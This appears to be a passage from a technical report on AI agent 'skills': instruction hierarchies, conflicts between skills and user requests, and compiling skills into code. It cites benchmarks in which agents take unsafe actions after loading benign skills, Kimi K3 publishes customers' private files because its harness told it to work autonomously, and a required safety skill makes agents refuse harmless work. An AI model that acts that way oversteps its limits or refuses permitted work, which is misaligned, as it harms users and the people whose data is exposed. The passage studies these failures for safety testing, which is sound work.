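AI models that check reports against traces are not always reliable. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study, an AI checker accepted 66 of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36. Yang and colleagues had better results with GPT-6 Astra. When they told it which kinds of error to look for, its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93%, about 13 points higher than when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims.

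Even a perfectly checked trace may not show every effect of a skill or every step the agent took. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* points out that a skill's name and description can affect an agent that never loads the body. With the expense skill, a trace can show that the agent opened SKILL.md, ran the ledger script, opened the bank statement before filling in the template and deleted the temporary copy. It may not show whether the agent compared the totals, because a model can do that without calling a tool.

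A tester cannot tell from one trace whether the agent would have opened the bank statement without the skill. But the tester can run the same task repeatedly with and without the skill, and compare the agent's actions as well as its answers. If the agent opened the statement in 18 of 20 runs with the skill and 4 of 20 without it, the skill would explain most of the difference, even if every report looked the same and the agent never mentioned the skill.

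## What happens when a skill conflicts with the user, the system prompt or another skill?

An agent can load a skill, understand it and still do something else, because the skill is only one of several sources of instructions in its context. When the expense skill arrives, the context may already contain:

- the system prompt, in which the company that built the product (the developer or operator) sets its rules
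- instruction files from the project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md
- the user's messages
- results from tools, including files and web pages the agent has read
- notes the agent saved in earlier sessions (memory)

A loaded skill is hard to place in this list. If the agent opens SKILL.md with a file reader, the text arrives as a tool result, as a web page would. But someone installed the skill for the agent to follow, which makes it more like a system prompt.

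### Where a skill ranks

AI companies train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives some sources priority over others. In the version Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, system messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool results. Ranking tool results lowest helps protect users from planted instructions, such as a hidden one on a web page to email their files to a stranger.

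OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority (OpenAI, *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). Neither developers nor users can override the hard rules at the top. Below those, developers direct the model within OpenAI's limits, and users direct it within the developer's. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged.

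OpenAI's levels depend on whether an instruction comes from OpenAI itself, a developer or a user, so a skill's rank depends on whose instruction the model takes it to be. According to *OpenAI Codex*, a set of third-party notes, Codex can load skills from the project's repository, the user's own folder or a folder for administrators. Skills with identical text could therefore rank differently. An administrator's expense skill could plausibly rank with the developer's instructions, and a user's own skill with the user's. A skill that came with a downloaded repository might deserve no authority at all, since the 2025 Spec put "untrusted text" at the bottom, as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

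Anthropic's constitution describes how Claude should act. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should give Anthropic, operators and users roughly descending levels of trust, and treat instructions in documents and tool results as information, not as orders. A skill file is a document, but an operator or user has deliberately installed it, which raises the question of whether Claude should treat its instructions as information or as orders.

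The harnesses have rankings too, but these mostly determine which text the model receives. For example, when skills share a name, Claude Code's ranking determines which file loads, but not whether that file outranks the user. *The Codex CLI Instruction Stack* (2026), a practitioner's guide, ranks six sources for Codex, with the administrator's enforced settings first, AGENTS.md second and skills fifth. A harness can enforce an order between two values of the same setting, but when two instructions in the context conflict, the model has to choose between them.

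### When the user says "just finish it"

Suppose a user writes, "Do my October expense report. I'm in a hurry, so just finish it." The agent loads the expense skill and finds that the totals differ by $180. Step 3 of the skill then requires it to stop and ask.

There is a reasonable case for obeying the user. The report is theirs, and the rule exists to give them a say, which they have arguably just had. If they installed the skill themselves, it is their own standing instruction, and people expect a specific request today to replace a general one from months ago. Similarly, under the 2025 Model Spec, a later instruction usually replaced an earlier one at the same level. Mowshowitz notes that in October 2026 OpenAI also moved its principle on controlling side effects down to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. And if an agent keeps interrupting people who asked it not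 to, they will learn to approve its questions without reading them.

One reason to obey the skill is that the user spoke before anyone knew about the $180. "Just finish it" more likely means "don't bother me with details" than "ignore missing money". Asking takes the user a minute, whereas a wrong report could take much longer to fix. The new Spec supports asking here, because the model should check when it expects the person might not endorse their request on reflection. The employer may also have written the skill to protect itself, and then the employee may have no right to waive the rule. That argument is weaker for the expense skill, because an employer who wanted that protection would probably have told the agent to ask the finance department.

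The principle that later instructions replace earlier ones doesn't settle a conflict between a skill and the user's request. The agent reads the skill after the request, so the skill comes later in the context even though its author wrote it first. A person would consider the request more recent, but a model that goes by position might not.

Asking once seems right. The agent can state the difference and list the payments that don't match, so the user can decide quickly. A reply of "I know about that, go ahead" satisfies step 3 and ends the conflict. So does "just finish it", if the user says it after hearing about the $180. If nobody is there to answer, as in an overnight run, the agent should leave the template empty and explain why. The worst choice is to fill in the template without mentioning the difference, because the user then can't correct the agent's guess about what they wanted.

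The skill's author could prevent much of this difficulty by adding to step 3, "Ask even if the user wants no interruptions, unless they already know about the difference." OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.5 advises developers to be explicit about when a coding agent should continue and when it should ask for help.

The failure rates in SLBench combine mild pressure from the user with other difficulties, so they don't show how often urgency makes agents skip such a step. A cleaner test would use the same ledger with a neutral request, with "just finish it" and with an urgent deadline, and count how often the agent asked each time.

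### Position, role and label

A system prompt differs from other sources of instructions in at least three ways. It comes first, arrives in a message with a special technical role and usually carries a label such as "operator policy". If a model ignores the system prompt, any of these could be the reason. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, varied these three features separately with a benchmark called WhoWins.

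The benchmark has 1,080 scenarios, each with a task and up to five instructions that can't all be followed in one reply. In one, the model has to write a data file, and each of five sources specifies a different capitalisation style for the field names. In others, the instructions conflict over which tool to call first, where to save a file, the order of three steps or whether to refuse an action. The instructions come from the operator, the repository's configuration, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. Their wording stays the same while their delivery changes, so a program can check which one the model followed without an AI judge. The researchers collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open models in three families, and ran the Qwen models with and without step-by-step reasoning.

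When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed one of them. When the same instructions were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. Putting a rule first therefore helps if the conflicting rule is in the same message, but may not help if it comes in a later one.

The families also differed in how they treated the operator. The table gives the range within each family, again as a share of decided replies.

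| Family | Followed the later of two lines from the user, a tool or memory | Followed the operator's line when it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 69–89% | 6–17% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60–81% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 51–58% | 63–76% |

Every Qwen model usually abandoned a policy at the start of the system message when a later line contradicted it. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to put system and developer messages above the user's, usually kept to the policy when they followed either instruction. Across all replies, including the many that followed neither, gpt-oss-120b kept to the policy 51% of the time and gpt-oss-20b only 35%. This implies that about 45% of gpt-oss-20b's replies followed neither instruction and about 20% followed the later line.

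The system role could even be a disadvantage. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, every model followed an opening policy 6 to 49 percentage points less often in the real system message than when the same labelled text was in a user message. The role may not be the cause, because these models' chat formats also put the tool descriptions in the system or developer message, next to the policy. No model showed the drop in formatting tasks, which involved no task tools.

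Some models did better when given an explicit order of priority. The researchers numbered the instructions and told the models to follow the lower-numbered one when two conflicted. Qwen3.5-122B did so in 95% of decided replies with reasoning on, compared with 76% with reasoning off. Still, Laddha and colleagues conclude that no model in the study kept even two priority levels in order in at least 95% of all usable replies.

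None of the five sources was a loaded skill, but the tool result is the closest match for a skill that an agent opens with a file reader. When a user's line conflicted with a tool's, gpt-oss-120b followed the user in 69% of decided replies, and Qwen3.5-122B did so in 65% with reasoning on. If agents treat skills similarly, "just finish it" would often override step 3, but not always. The comparison is loose because the study mostly used one-line instructions about arbitrary choices, whereas a safeguard comes with a reason to follow it. The study also included no Claude models and none of OpenAI's current commercial models.

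Laddha and colleagues cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which phrases such as "CEO requires" in a user message influenced models more than the system role did. A user who writes "my director needs this now" may therefore affect the agent more than one who asks it to hurry, though neither message changes who has authority over the skill.

Models also rarely mentioned that they had dropped an instruction, so a user who reads only the reply will seldom learn of the conflict. Among replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions, at most 2.92% from any model flagged the conflict or hedged. The researchers searched for fixed keywords, so they may have missed warnings worded differently. Replies that asked which instruction to follow were probably excluded, so the figure doesn't show how often models ask.

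### Two skills for the same job

Skills can also conflict with each other, both when an agent has to choose between similar ones and when it loads them together. For *One Skill Takes Over*, Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026) wrote 16 pairs of skills for the same job, each with six rules and a worked example. They put both files from a pair in the model's system prompt, with an instruction to follow every rule that applied.

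One pair was for writing commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to code changes. The rules in each pair related to each other in four ways:

- **Contradictory:** one skill requires the first line to start with a label such as "feat:", the other with a ticket number.
- **Shared:** both require a line stating whether the change was tested.
- **Entangled:** one requires a signature as the last line, and the other requires the message to end with a reference. Both can hold if the reference comes just above the signature.
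- **Exclusive:** one requires a line explaining the reason for the change, and nothing in the other skill affects this.

Each skill had six rules, three of them exclusive and one of each other kind. A pair therefore had 12 rules, but an output can follow only one side of the contradiction and the shared rule appears twice, so a perfect output follows ten distinct rules. The researchers named one skill in each pair as the primary and counted its side of the contradiction as correct. An output that follows only the primary skill scores 6 out of 10. The researchers wrote a reference output for every case to prove that an output could follow all ten rules, and a program checked each rule.

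Models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when they had only that skill. With a second skill for the same job, the share fell to 61% or 62% on all seven models, which ranged from small open models to Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. Adding a skill for an unrelated job instead made no difference, so the extra length didn't cause the drop. Contradictions between the skills explain little of it, because each skill had five rules that could be followed whatever the other skill said, and models followed those 28 to 35 percentage points less often too.

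In 45% to 78% of outputs, the model followed all three rules unique to one skill and none of those unique to the other, which Razmara and colleagues call takeover. Given both commit skills, Qwen3-4B followed all six rules of the ticket-number skill but only the shared rule of the other. It left out the reason for the change, although the ticket-number skill didn't forbid including it.

The worked examples caused much of this. Without them, takeover fell to 7–41% on the six models tested this way. When only one skill kept its example, the models followed that skill in 67–93% of takeovers. The exception was Phi-4-mini, which nearly always followed whichever skill came second. When both files ended with the same example, one that obeyed both skills, takeover fell to 1–15%. The models apparently copied the example's format instead of working out an answer from the rules. Agents in real software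 tasks have made a similar mistake by treating a skill's example as a complete list of requirements.

The order of the files also mattered, but the direction of the effect depended on the model. The first skill dominated in 77% of the takeovers with GPT-4.1 and 24% with Qwen2.5-7B. Predicting which of two skills will dominate therefore requires knowing both the model and the order.

### Why a stated priority did not help

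Telling the models which skill took precedence barely improved the results. They followed 62% to 71% of the achievable rules, close to the 60% they would get by following one skill alone. Takeover still occurred in 36% to 82% of outputs, and with GPT-4.1 it rose from 77% to 82%.

This is probably because the ranking in the priority line applied only "if two loaded skills give conflicting instructions," and only one pair of rules conflicted. Otherwise, the model was supposed to follow everything. Most of the lost rules conflicted with nothing, so a ranking could not bring them back. Likewise, an instruction hierarchy can settle a contradiction, but it can't restore compatible instructions that the model has dropped.

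A stronger instruction to treat the skills as complementary and apply both worked better on Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. It ended takeover in both and raised the share of achievable rules followed to 88% or 89%. But only about one output in five followed all ten rules, mainly because the models still mishandled the entangled ones.

The most effective fix was to merge each pair of skills into one file before the task. When Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the merged skills, all seven models followed 96% to 99% of the achievable rules, and 68% to 94% of their outputs were perfect. Each merged file ended with an example that obeyed both skills. Removing that example lowered the share of perfect outputs by 14 to 52 points on the six models in that test. Models that merged the files for themselves did worse, partly because their examples often broke a rule, and an incorrect example helped little or not at all.

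These were invented skills for short pieces of text, and the models had no tools. Opus 5.5 only wrote merged files, so the study doesn't show whether a model of its strength would let one skill take over. Evidence from a real harness suggests a smaller effect. When Yan and colleagues gave Claude Code a second public skill for the same job, the original skill lost roughly a fifth of its runs, mostly because the agent never opened it. Razmara and colleagues found that, in the runs that used both skills, agents met the first skill's requirements about 8 points less often than with that skill alone.

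The expense skill could lose its safeguard this way. Suppose an employee also has a personal skill for expense reports that ends with an example. The personal skill doesn't forbid asking about a discrepancy, but its example goes straight from the ledger to the finished report. An agent that copies the example won't ask about the $180, and adding a line that gives the company's skill priority may not change that.

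### Merging larger sets of skills

Merging skills by hand becomes impractical when many of them interact. *SkillFusion* (Huang, Zhao et al., 2026) automates the process in three stages. First, a model splits each skill into single requirements and records what each one governs, such as format or tool use, and when it applies. Next, the system selects pairs of requirements that govern the same thing in overlapping situations, and a model classifies each pair. A second model challenges any low-confidence classifications. Finally, the system resolves the pairs and writes one merged skill.

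The resolution depends on the kind of interaction:

- In a **hard conflict**, two requirements demand incompatible actions. The merged skill specifies when each applies or, if no condition separates them, which has priority.
- In a **soft conflict**, two preferences pull in different directions, such as short code and extensive comments. The system writes a more precise instruction compatible with both.
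- In the case of **redundancy**, two requirements overlap, and the system keeps the more specific one.

The researchers used SkillFusion to merge sets of five public skills, then tested the merged skills on spreadsheet, web-browsing and software tasks. Success was 4.8, 4.0 and 3.8 points higher, respectively, than when a model rewrote the skills together, criticised the result and revised it. The 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, but they cover only variation between runs. Each method produced only one merged file per set of skills, so merging them again could give a different result.

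Merging skills seems to have helped mostly by giving agents better instructions, rather than by making them follow instructions more closely. On the spreadsheet tasks, an AI judge found that agents satisfied 62.3% of the instructions in the merged skill and 62.1% of those in the original skills when these were simply joined together. The figures are hard to compare because the instructions differ.

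In a separate test on short programming exercises, Huang and colleagues measured the harm from each kind of interaction. Models solved 82.3% of the exercises with a single skill, 77.6% with soft conflicts, 75.8% with redundant instructions, 71.6% with hard conflicts and 63.1% with all three. Redundant instructions also lowered success, so a reviewer who looks only for contradictions would miss some of the harm.

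Automatic merging also introduces errors. Human auditors checked 300 pairs of requirements and found 60 incompatible. The system caught 50 of those and wrongly flagged nine compatible pairs. In the programming test, the merged skill kept or covered 54 of the 60 original requirements and lost the other six. If a merge dropped the $50 rule in the same way, a person who had approved the original expense skill would have no reason to suspect it.

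### What one file leaves out

A reviewer who has only `expense-report` can't tell which other instructions the agent will receive. The reviewer can easily find some of them by reading the project's AGENTS.md and the other installed skills, and can look for worked examples that omit the question about discrepancies. Similarly, the documentation for vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, requires contributors to search all the linked guides for contradictions and combine conflicting rules into one before they add a rule for agents.

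The reviewer may be unable to see other instructions, because companies that host models can add system prompts that users never see. The reviewer may also not know whether the harness will deliver the skill as a system message, a user message or a tool result, or what will come after it. In WhoWins, differences like these changed which instruction a model followed, even though the wording stayed the same.

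When the reviewer reads the file, the user hasn't yet written "just finish it", and the agent hasn't yet saved a memory note saying that this user dislikes questions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, under the revised Model Spec, such memories should inform the model's understanding of what people want. So an agent could have a legitimate reason to ask fewer questions, even if the skill doesn't mention it. The reviewer can still test the most likely conflicts in advance by running the skill with an impatient user, with a second expense skill and with a saved note about interruptions, and checking each time whether the agent asks about the $180.

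## What happens when a skill pulls against a model's training?

A skill can also conflict with the habits a model has from training. Sometimes the model follows a habit instead of one of the skill's steps. An agent that usually writes its own code may total the ledger that way and never run the expense skill's bundled script. In other cases, following the skill makes the model less cautious. If a user asks for an expense report based on invented receipts, a model that would normally object might follow the skill's five steps and hand over the report.

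Researchers can seldom trace a habit to training. Instead, they withhold an instruction, see what the model does, and treat that as its default.

### Habits that displace written steps

*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tested models on eight kinds of counter-intuitive instruction and found that they often followed familiar patterns instead. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in coding agents. Each of its 60 programming tasks came with 25 to 35 rules, spread across the system prompt, project files, tool and skill descriptions, and the user's messages. Twelve models each attempted every task three times.

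To find out which rules went against the models' default behavior, the researchers ran tasks on nine model versions with the rule withheld. They called a rule "against-prior" if at least five of the nine versions broke it. For rules without this evidence, they used labels from earlier curation.

Every model did worse on against-prior rules than on the full set. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the twelve, satisfied 78.6% of against-prior rules and 85.9% of all rules. The gap averaged 5.8 points across the models. This understates the difference, because against-prior rules make up 52% of the full set. Compared with the remaining rules, the average gap is about

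5.8 / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 12 points

GPT-5.2 judged most of the rules, and a different judge agreed with it on only 62% of a small sample. But the gap was 13.1 points among the 13% of verdicts that programs decided by fixed checks, so the judge did not create it. Effort could still explain the gap, since a rule that opposes a default may require more work, and agents may skip laborious steps regardless of their habits. The labels also describe what most of the nine versions did, which may differ from the habits of the model under test. *ReFormBench* (2026), a test of formatting, avoids this problem by using each model's own unprompted answers to choose its targets.

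Even very consistent defaults can be easy to override. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on small programming tasks with two equally valid solutions, such as returning a task's ID as a number or as text. With no relevant code to copy, the agents chose the same solution in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing code used the other solution, they followed the code in 359 of 360 runs.

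The researchers then added a written rule that contradicted the existing code and said that it took precedence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol followed the rule in 59 of 60 runs, even when it also opposed their default, as with text IDs. An example of the desired code worked in only 38 of 60 runs. For text IDs, GPT-6 Sol always followed the example and Sonnet 4.6 never did. In four open-source projects, a rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120. Claude Code gives such rules some support by telling the model, when it introduces CLAUDE.md, that the instructions override any default behaviour, according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026).

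These tasks had a single extra rule, and obeying it took no more effort than breaking it. Agents in *Harness-IF* had at least 25 rules to follow, which may explain why they did worse. Agents may also be less likely to follow a rule in a skill than one in a project file. When Huang and colleagues gave nine older models conflicting instructions from different sources, the models followed skill descriptions least. The results from Zhu and colleagues show that a clear rule can replace a coding convention, but they are weaker evidence that an agent will do a tedious cleanup step at the end of a long skill.

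In real projects, agents seem to follow most instructions either always or never. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked code changes by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex against the projects' instruction files. Of 2,053 instructions, agents followed 54.4% in every relevant change and 37.3% in none. This could happen if agents follow the instructions that match what they would do anyway and ignore the rest. The study can't test this because it has no record of what the agents do without the instructions.

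The split is also partly an artefact, because a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant change and could only score 0% or 100%. However, 86% of instructions with at least five relevant changes were still at one extreme. The researchers used generated scripts to measure compliance, and when one researcher checked 94 of the scripts, 27 did not measure the instruction properly. Many of these 27 treated an example in the file as a strict requirement, which would make agents look less compliant than they were.

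Written instructions can change which tools an agent uses. Voria and colleagues cite a finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that agents use tools named in a project's instruction file far more often than other tools. The Viper skill in *SWE-Skills-Bench* similarly affected agents' choice of library.

### Why skill-exclusive requirements are the hardest test

An agent that normally checks a ledger against the bank statement will pass a test of step 2 of the expense skill even if it ignores the file. Skill-exclusive requirements are meant to rule out such coincidences. Han and colleagues also kept the skill's formats, tool names and parameters out of the user's request, so the agent could not pick them up there.

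Even skill-exclusive requirements differ in whether they conflict with a model's habits. The $50 limit only adds missing information, whereas the instruction to run the bundled script has to override the model's habit of writing new code. SKILL-USE combines both kinds of requirement in one compliance score, so a low score does not show whether a habit interfered. Repeating the task without the skill would help. If the agent made the same mistake both times, a habit would be the likely cause.

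### Harmless skills and unsafe actions

A skill can replace a model's useful habits as well as its bad ones. SkillsBench attributes lower scores on three tasks to skills that replaced the model's own stronger approach, though the drops were small enough to be due to chance. It would matter more if a skill replaced the model's caution.

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests with and without skills written for harmless work. One request was to microwave a mobile phone. Without skills, the agent recognised the danger and refused. With general instructions for household tasks, it still recognised the danger but put the phone in and switched on the microwave.

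The study used 150 harmful requests from SafeAgentBench (simulated household tasks), 101 from AgentHarm (tasks with online and other tools) and 65 from LPS-Bench (simulated computer work). It tested five fairly small models: Qwen3-30B, gpt-oss-20b, Mistral-24B, Nemotron-30B and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5.4-nano wrote the skills from successful runs on harmless tasks. For each request, a search program put the three most relevant skills in the prompt, so the agent did not have to decide to load them. The tools and safety instructions were the same with and without skills.

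The main measure was the unsafe action rate, the share of harmful requests on which the agent took at least one action that broke the benchmark's safety rules. Skills raised this rate for every model on every benchmark, by an average of 10.3 percentage points. Skills also raised success on harmless tasks by the same average amount. Skills written by experts raised the unsafe action rate by 12.7 points.

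Zhang and colleagues also tried randomly chosen skills and neutral text of the same length as the relevant skills. The table shows unsafe action rates averaged over the five models.

| Benchmark | No skill | Neutral text | Random skills | Relevant skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgentBench | 55.2% | 54.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% |
| AgentHarm | 24.7% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 30.9% |
| LPS-Bench | 49.5% | 42.1% | 48.0% | 58.5% |
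| All three | 43.1% | 39.1% | 43.4% | 53.4% |

Random skills made almost no difference to safety overall, so having instructions in the prompt was not enough to make agents less safe, and the skills had to fit the request. Random skills did make agents less safe on SafeAgentBench, perhaps because household tasks share so many actions that a random skill often applies.

The results for Qwen3-30B suggest that chance does not explain the rise in unsafe runs. Skills turned 50 safe runs into unsafe ones and only 11 unsafe runs into safe ones. On AgentHarm alone, 14 runs became unsafe and 6 became safe, a difference that could be chance. In 24 of the 50 newly unsafe runs, the agent never achieved the harmful goal, so counting only completed harm would have missed them.

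Zhang and colleagues then gave Qwen3-30B different parts of the relevant skills. A skill's description covers its purpose, inputs and expected outcome, and its procedure contains the numbered steps.

| Text in the prompt | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Description only | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
| Procedure only | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
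| Full skill | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| Original record of the harmless run | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |

The unsafe action rate was 11.4, 18.8 and 6.1 points higher with only the procedure than with only the description. The LPS-Bench difference is four requests. The two versions also differ in length, with the procedure longer in the published examples, but length is unlikely to be the main cause because neutral text as long as the full skills lowered this model's rate on all three benchmarks. The original records were also less harmful than the skills written from them. Turning experience into instructions therefore seems to matter, though it also changes the length and wording.

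Improving a skill can also make unsafe actions more common. The researchers revised the skills over 100 rounds on two of the benchmarks, keeping changes that helped with harmless tasks. Success on those tasks rose by another 9.6 points, and the unsafe action rate rose by another 4.9 points. An author who tests a skill only on harmless tasks would miss the added risk.

### Permission, completion or ability

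The simplest explanation for the rise in unsafe actions is that skills make agents more capable. Without a skill, an agent may be willing to carry out a harmful request but fail, for instance by calling a tool incorrectly. The unsafe action rate includes only actions the agent carried out, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how often agents refused. Greater ability could therefore explain much of the rise, but not the microwave example, where the agent refused without the skills.

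The model may also treat a relevant procedure as permission. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, describes a case where a model reasoned this way about its harness's instructions. The user asked Kimi K3, running in Codex, to make customers' support files downloadable by anyone. The model recognised that this would expose private data and considered stopping, but then reasoned that the harness had told it to work autonomously without asking for approval, and published the files.

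A procedure might also focus the model on finishing the task. The published skills end by having the agent confirm that every action succeeded, and none includes a step for considering whether the request is acceptable.

The experiments show that relevance and procedural steps matter, but all of these explanations predict that. Telling them apart would require further changes to the skill. If adding "This procedure does not authorise any request" lowered the unsafe action rate, that would support the permission explanation. If removing the final check lowered the rate, that would make the explanation based on attention to completion more likely. Counting refusals with and without the skill would show how much of the rise in unsafe actions comes from greater ability.

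A safeguard can work even if this question is unanswered. Zhang and colleagues had a separate model check each action before Qwen3-30B carried it out. The checker saw the request and the action but not the skill. With skills in use, the checker cut the unsafe action rate from 86.7% to 44.0% on SafeAgentBench, from 30.7% to 6.9% on AgentHarm and from 66.2% to 20.0% on LPS-Bench. With both skills and the checker, the agent still did slightly better on harmless tasks than with neither.

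### When agents decline a skill's harmful step

*OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) paired 263 risky skills from public marketplaces with harmless requests and tested 13 models in Codex, Gemini CLI and Claude Code. A system prompt told agents to put the user's goal ahead of the skill and to take hidden risks into account, so agents without such a warning might do worse.

Agents took the risky action in 17% of tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and 53% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They acted without any sign of noticing the risk in 13% to 49% of tasks, depending on the model and harness. They reported a risk but acted anyway, or warned the user too late, in only 2% to 8%. Obviously malicious skills led to unsafe actions in 22.0% of tasks on average, compared with 35.6% for skills whose actions would be acceptable with the user's clear permission.

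An agent can decline a harmful step without refusing the whole task. GPT-5.4 in Codex never abandoned a task after a warning, but in 74% of tasks it warned the user, avoided the risky step and finished the job safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code did this in 36% of tasks and stopped altogether in another 38%. Counting only refusals would greatly understate GPT-5.4's caution. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) also found that an agent can have a low refusal rate without often carrying out harmful requests. GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of harmful requests on its own and 8.7% as part of an agent called DrugAgent, but harmful requests rarely succeeded in either case (2.7% and 1.3%).

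A skill can also make an agent more cautious, provided the agent loads it. Liu and colleagues wrote a skill containing safety advice. Claude Haiku 4.5 took risky actions in 20.5% of tasks without the skill, 16.3% when loading it was optional, and 7.2% when the model had to load it first. But across four models, requiring agents to load the skill also made them overcautious with 22.5% of harmless skills, compared with 1.9% when loading was optional.

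It is less clear how consistently a model declines the same step, because *OpenSkillRisk* reports only one result per task for each model and harness. In another *V³AST-Bench* run with the same harness instruction, Kimi K3 interpreted the instruction as being about finishing tasks, not bypassing safety judgment, and stopped. Behavior can also change within a run. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) found that some phone agents began a harmful task and then refused partway through. Testers therefore have to follow each run to the end, because an agent that loads a harmful skill and starts on it may still decline the harmful step.

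The effect of a skill depends on the model as well as the file. A reviewer may rightly find nothing harmful in `expense-report`, but the skill could still make an agent more likely to complete a report from invented receipts. A harmful step in a skill may do no damage if the model refuses it, but serious damage if the model doesn't detect the risk. A reviewer should reject such a skill in either case. A team that changes its model needs to retest its skills, including with harmful requests, even if the files haven't changed.

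## Does writing a skill as code make behaviour match it?

A skill's effect depends on the model largely because the model decides at every step what the text requires next. Code can fix some of those decisions in advance. If a program always checks the bank statement before it opens the template, the order of those steps doesn't depend on the model.

A procedure can take four forms, which differ in how much they leave to the model.

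| Form | What chooses the next step | What is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | The model | Nothing |
| Prose with bundled scripts | The model, except inside a script | What each script does once it runs |
| Pseudocode | The model | Nothing, though order and conditions are explicit |
| Program that calls the model for judgments | The program | Order, conditions and required calls |

The expense skill is prose with one bundled script. The script adds up the ledger the same way every time, but the model still decides whether to run it and what to do with the totals. Skill compilation turns the whole procedure into a program that calls the model only for steps that need judgment.

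### The expense skill as a program

Here is one possible translation. Lines marked FIXED do the same thing with any model. Lines marked MODEL always run at that point, but their result depends on the model.

```
def expense_report(ledger, statement):
    totals, copy = run_total_ledger(ledger)            # FIXED
    try:
        spent = ask_model("Add up the payments that "
                          "belong in the report.",
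                          statement)                   # MODEL
        gap = abs(totals.sum - spent)                  # FIXED
        if gap > 50:                                   # FIXED
            reply = ask_user(f"The totals differ by "
                             f"${gap}. Continue?")     # FIXED
            if not ask_model("Does this reply say to "
                             "continue?", reply):      # MODEL
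                return "Stopped: totals do not match."
        rows = ask_model("Assign each expense to a "
                         "template row.", ledger)      # MODEL
        fill_template("assets/template.xlsx", rows)    # FIXED
    finally:
        delete(copy)                                   # FIXED
```

An agent running this program can't skip the bank statement or fill in the template before the user answers. A user who wrote "just finish it" would still get the question. But the program guarantees only that it asks when the *calculated* difference exceeds $50. If the model misreads the statement and calculates a $180 difference as $20, the program fills in the template without asking.

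The translation also settles points that the prose left open. It applies the $50 limit to the overall total rather than to each spending category, and it deletes the copy even if the user says to stop. It also contains a mistake, because the ledger script runs before the `try` block, so if the script crashes after making its copy, nothing deletes it. A reviewer who approved the prose would have to read the program to find this mistake.

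Code does make some properties easier to check. WorldBuilder013 and Li (2026), in *HEXIS*, compile skills into state machines, which are programs drawn as a set of states with conditions for moving between them. To confirm that operation A always comes before operation B, their compiler removes every state that performs A and looks for a remaining route to B:

B ∩ Reach(M − A) = ∅

Here M is the machine, A and B are the sets of states that perform each operation, and Reach gives the states the machine can still get to from the start. If none of those states are in B, the machine can't perform B's operation before A's. In the expense program, removing the comparison leaves no route to the template. Nobody can run this check on SKILL.md, because the model could take any route.

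### What remains outside the program

Much can still vary when skills are code. In Voyager, a Minecraft agent, GPT-4 wrote new programs that built on the stored ones. Wang and colleagues report that in doing so GPT-4 sometimes called functions that didn't exist or tried to use cobblestone as fuel, which the game doesn't allow.

*Voyager* also tested its skill library with another agent, AutoGPT. On four new tasks with three attempts each, the Voyager agent succeeded in all 12 attempts and AutoGPT in four. AutoGPT had failed all 12 without the library, so the code helped, but the result depended heavily on the agent using it. A later system, *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), gives each code skill typed inputs and explicit conditions that must hold before and after it runs, but the agent still has to select the skill and call it.

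The expense program has the same limits. An agent that doesn't recognise "sort out my October spending" as a task for the program won't call it, and one that passes in September's ledger will get a checked report for the wrong month. An agent with a command line can also edit the program or write directly into the template. The $50 rule is binding only if the harness prevents the agent from producing the report any other way.

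### SIGIL: compiling compliance procedures

*SIGIL* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2026) presents a four-stage compiler for existing skills and measures how closely agents follow the compiled versions.

1. A model extracts each requirement from the skill, along with the passage it comes from, the conditions under which it applies, and whether it is required, optional or prohibited. A second model call looks for omissions.
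2. The model arranges the requirements into a graph built from 13 kinds of instruction. Some ask a model to choose or write something, some call a tool, and others control branching and repetition. One hands a whole subtask to an agent when the skill leaves its steps open.
3. The compiler checks the graph for missing requirements, broken references and inconsistent data, and repairs what it can. If errors remain after a set number of repairs, compilation fails.
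4. Fixed rules turn the graph into a program, with no further model calls.

The main example is a public skill for handling health data under the US privacy law HIPAA. Before sending protected health information to an outside company, the agent must confirm that the company has signed an agreement covering such data. In the compiled version, a model judges whether the input contains protected information. If it does, the program looks up the agreement and blocks the transfer unless a valid one exists. The model can't skip this lookup, but the program may never reach it if the model fails to recognise a patient's details as protected.

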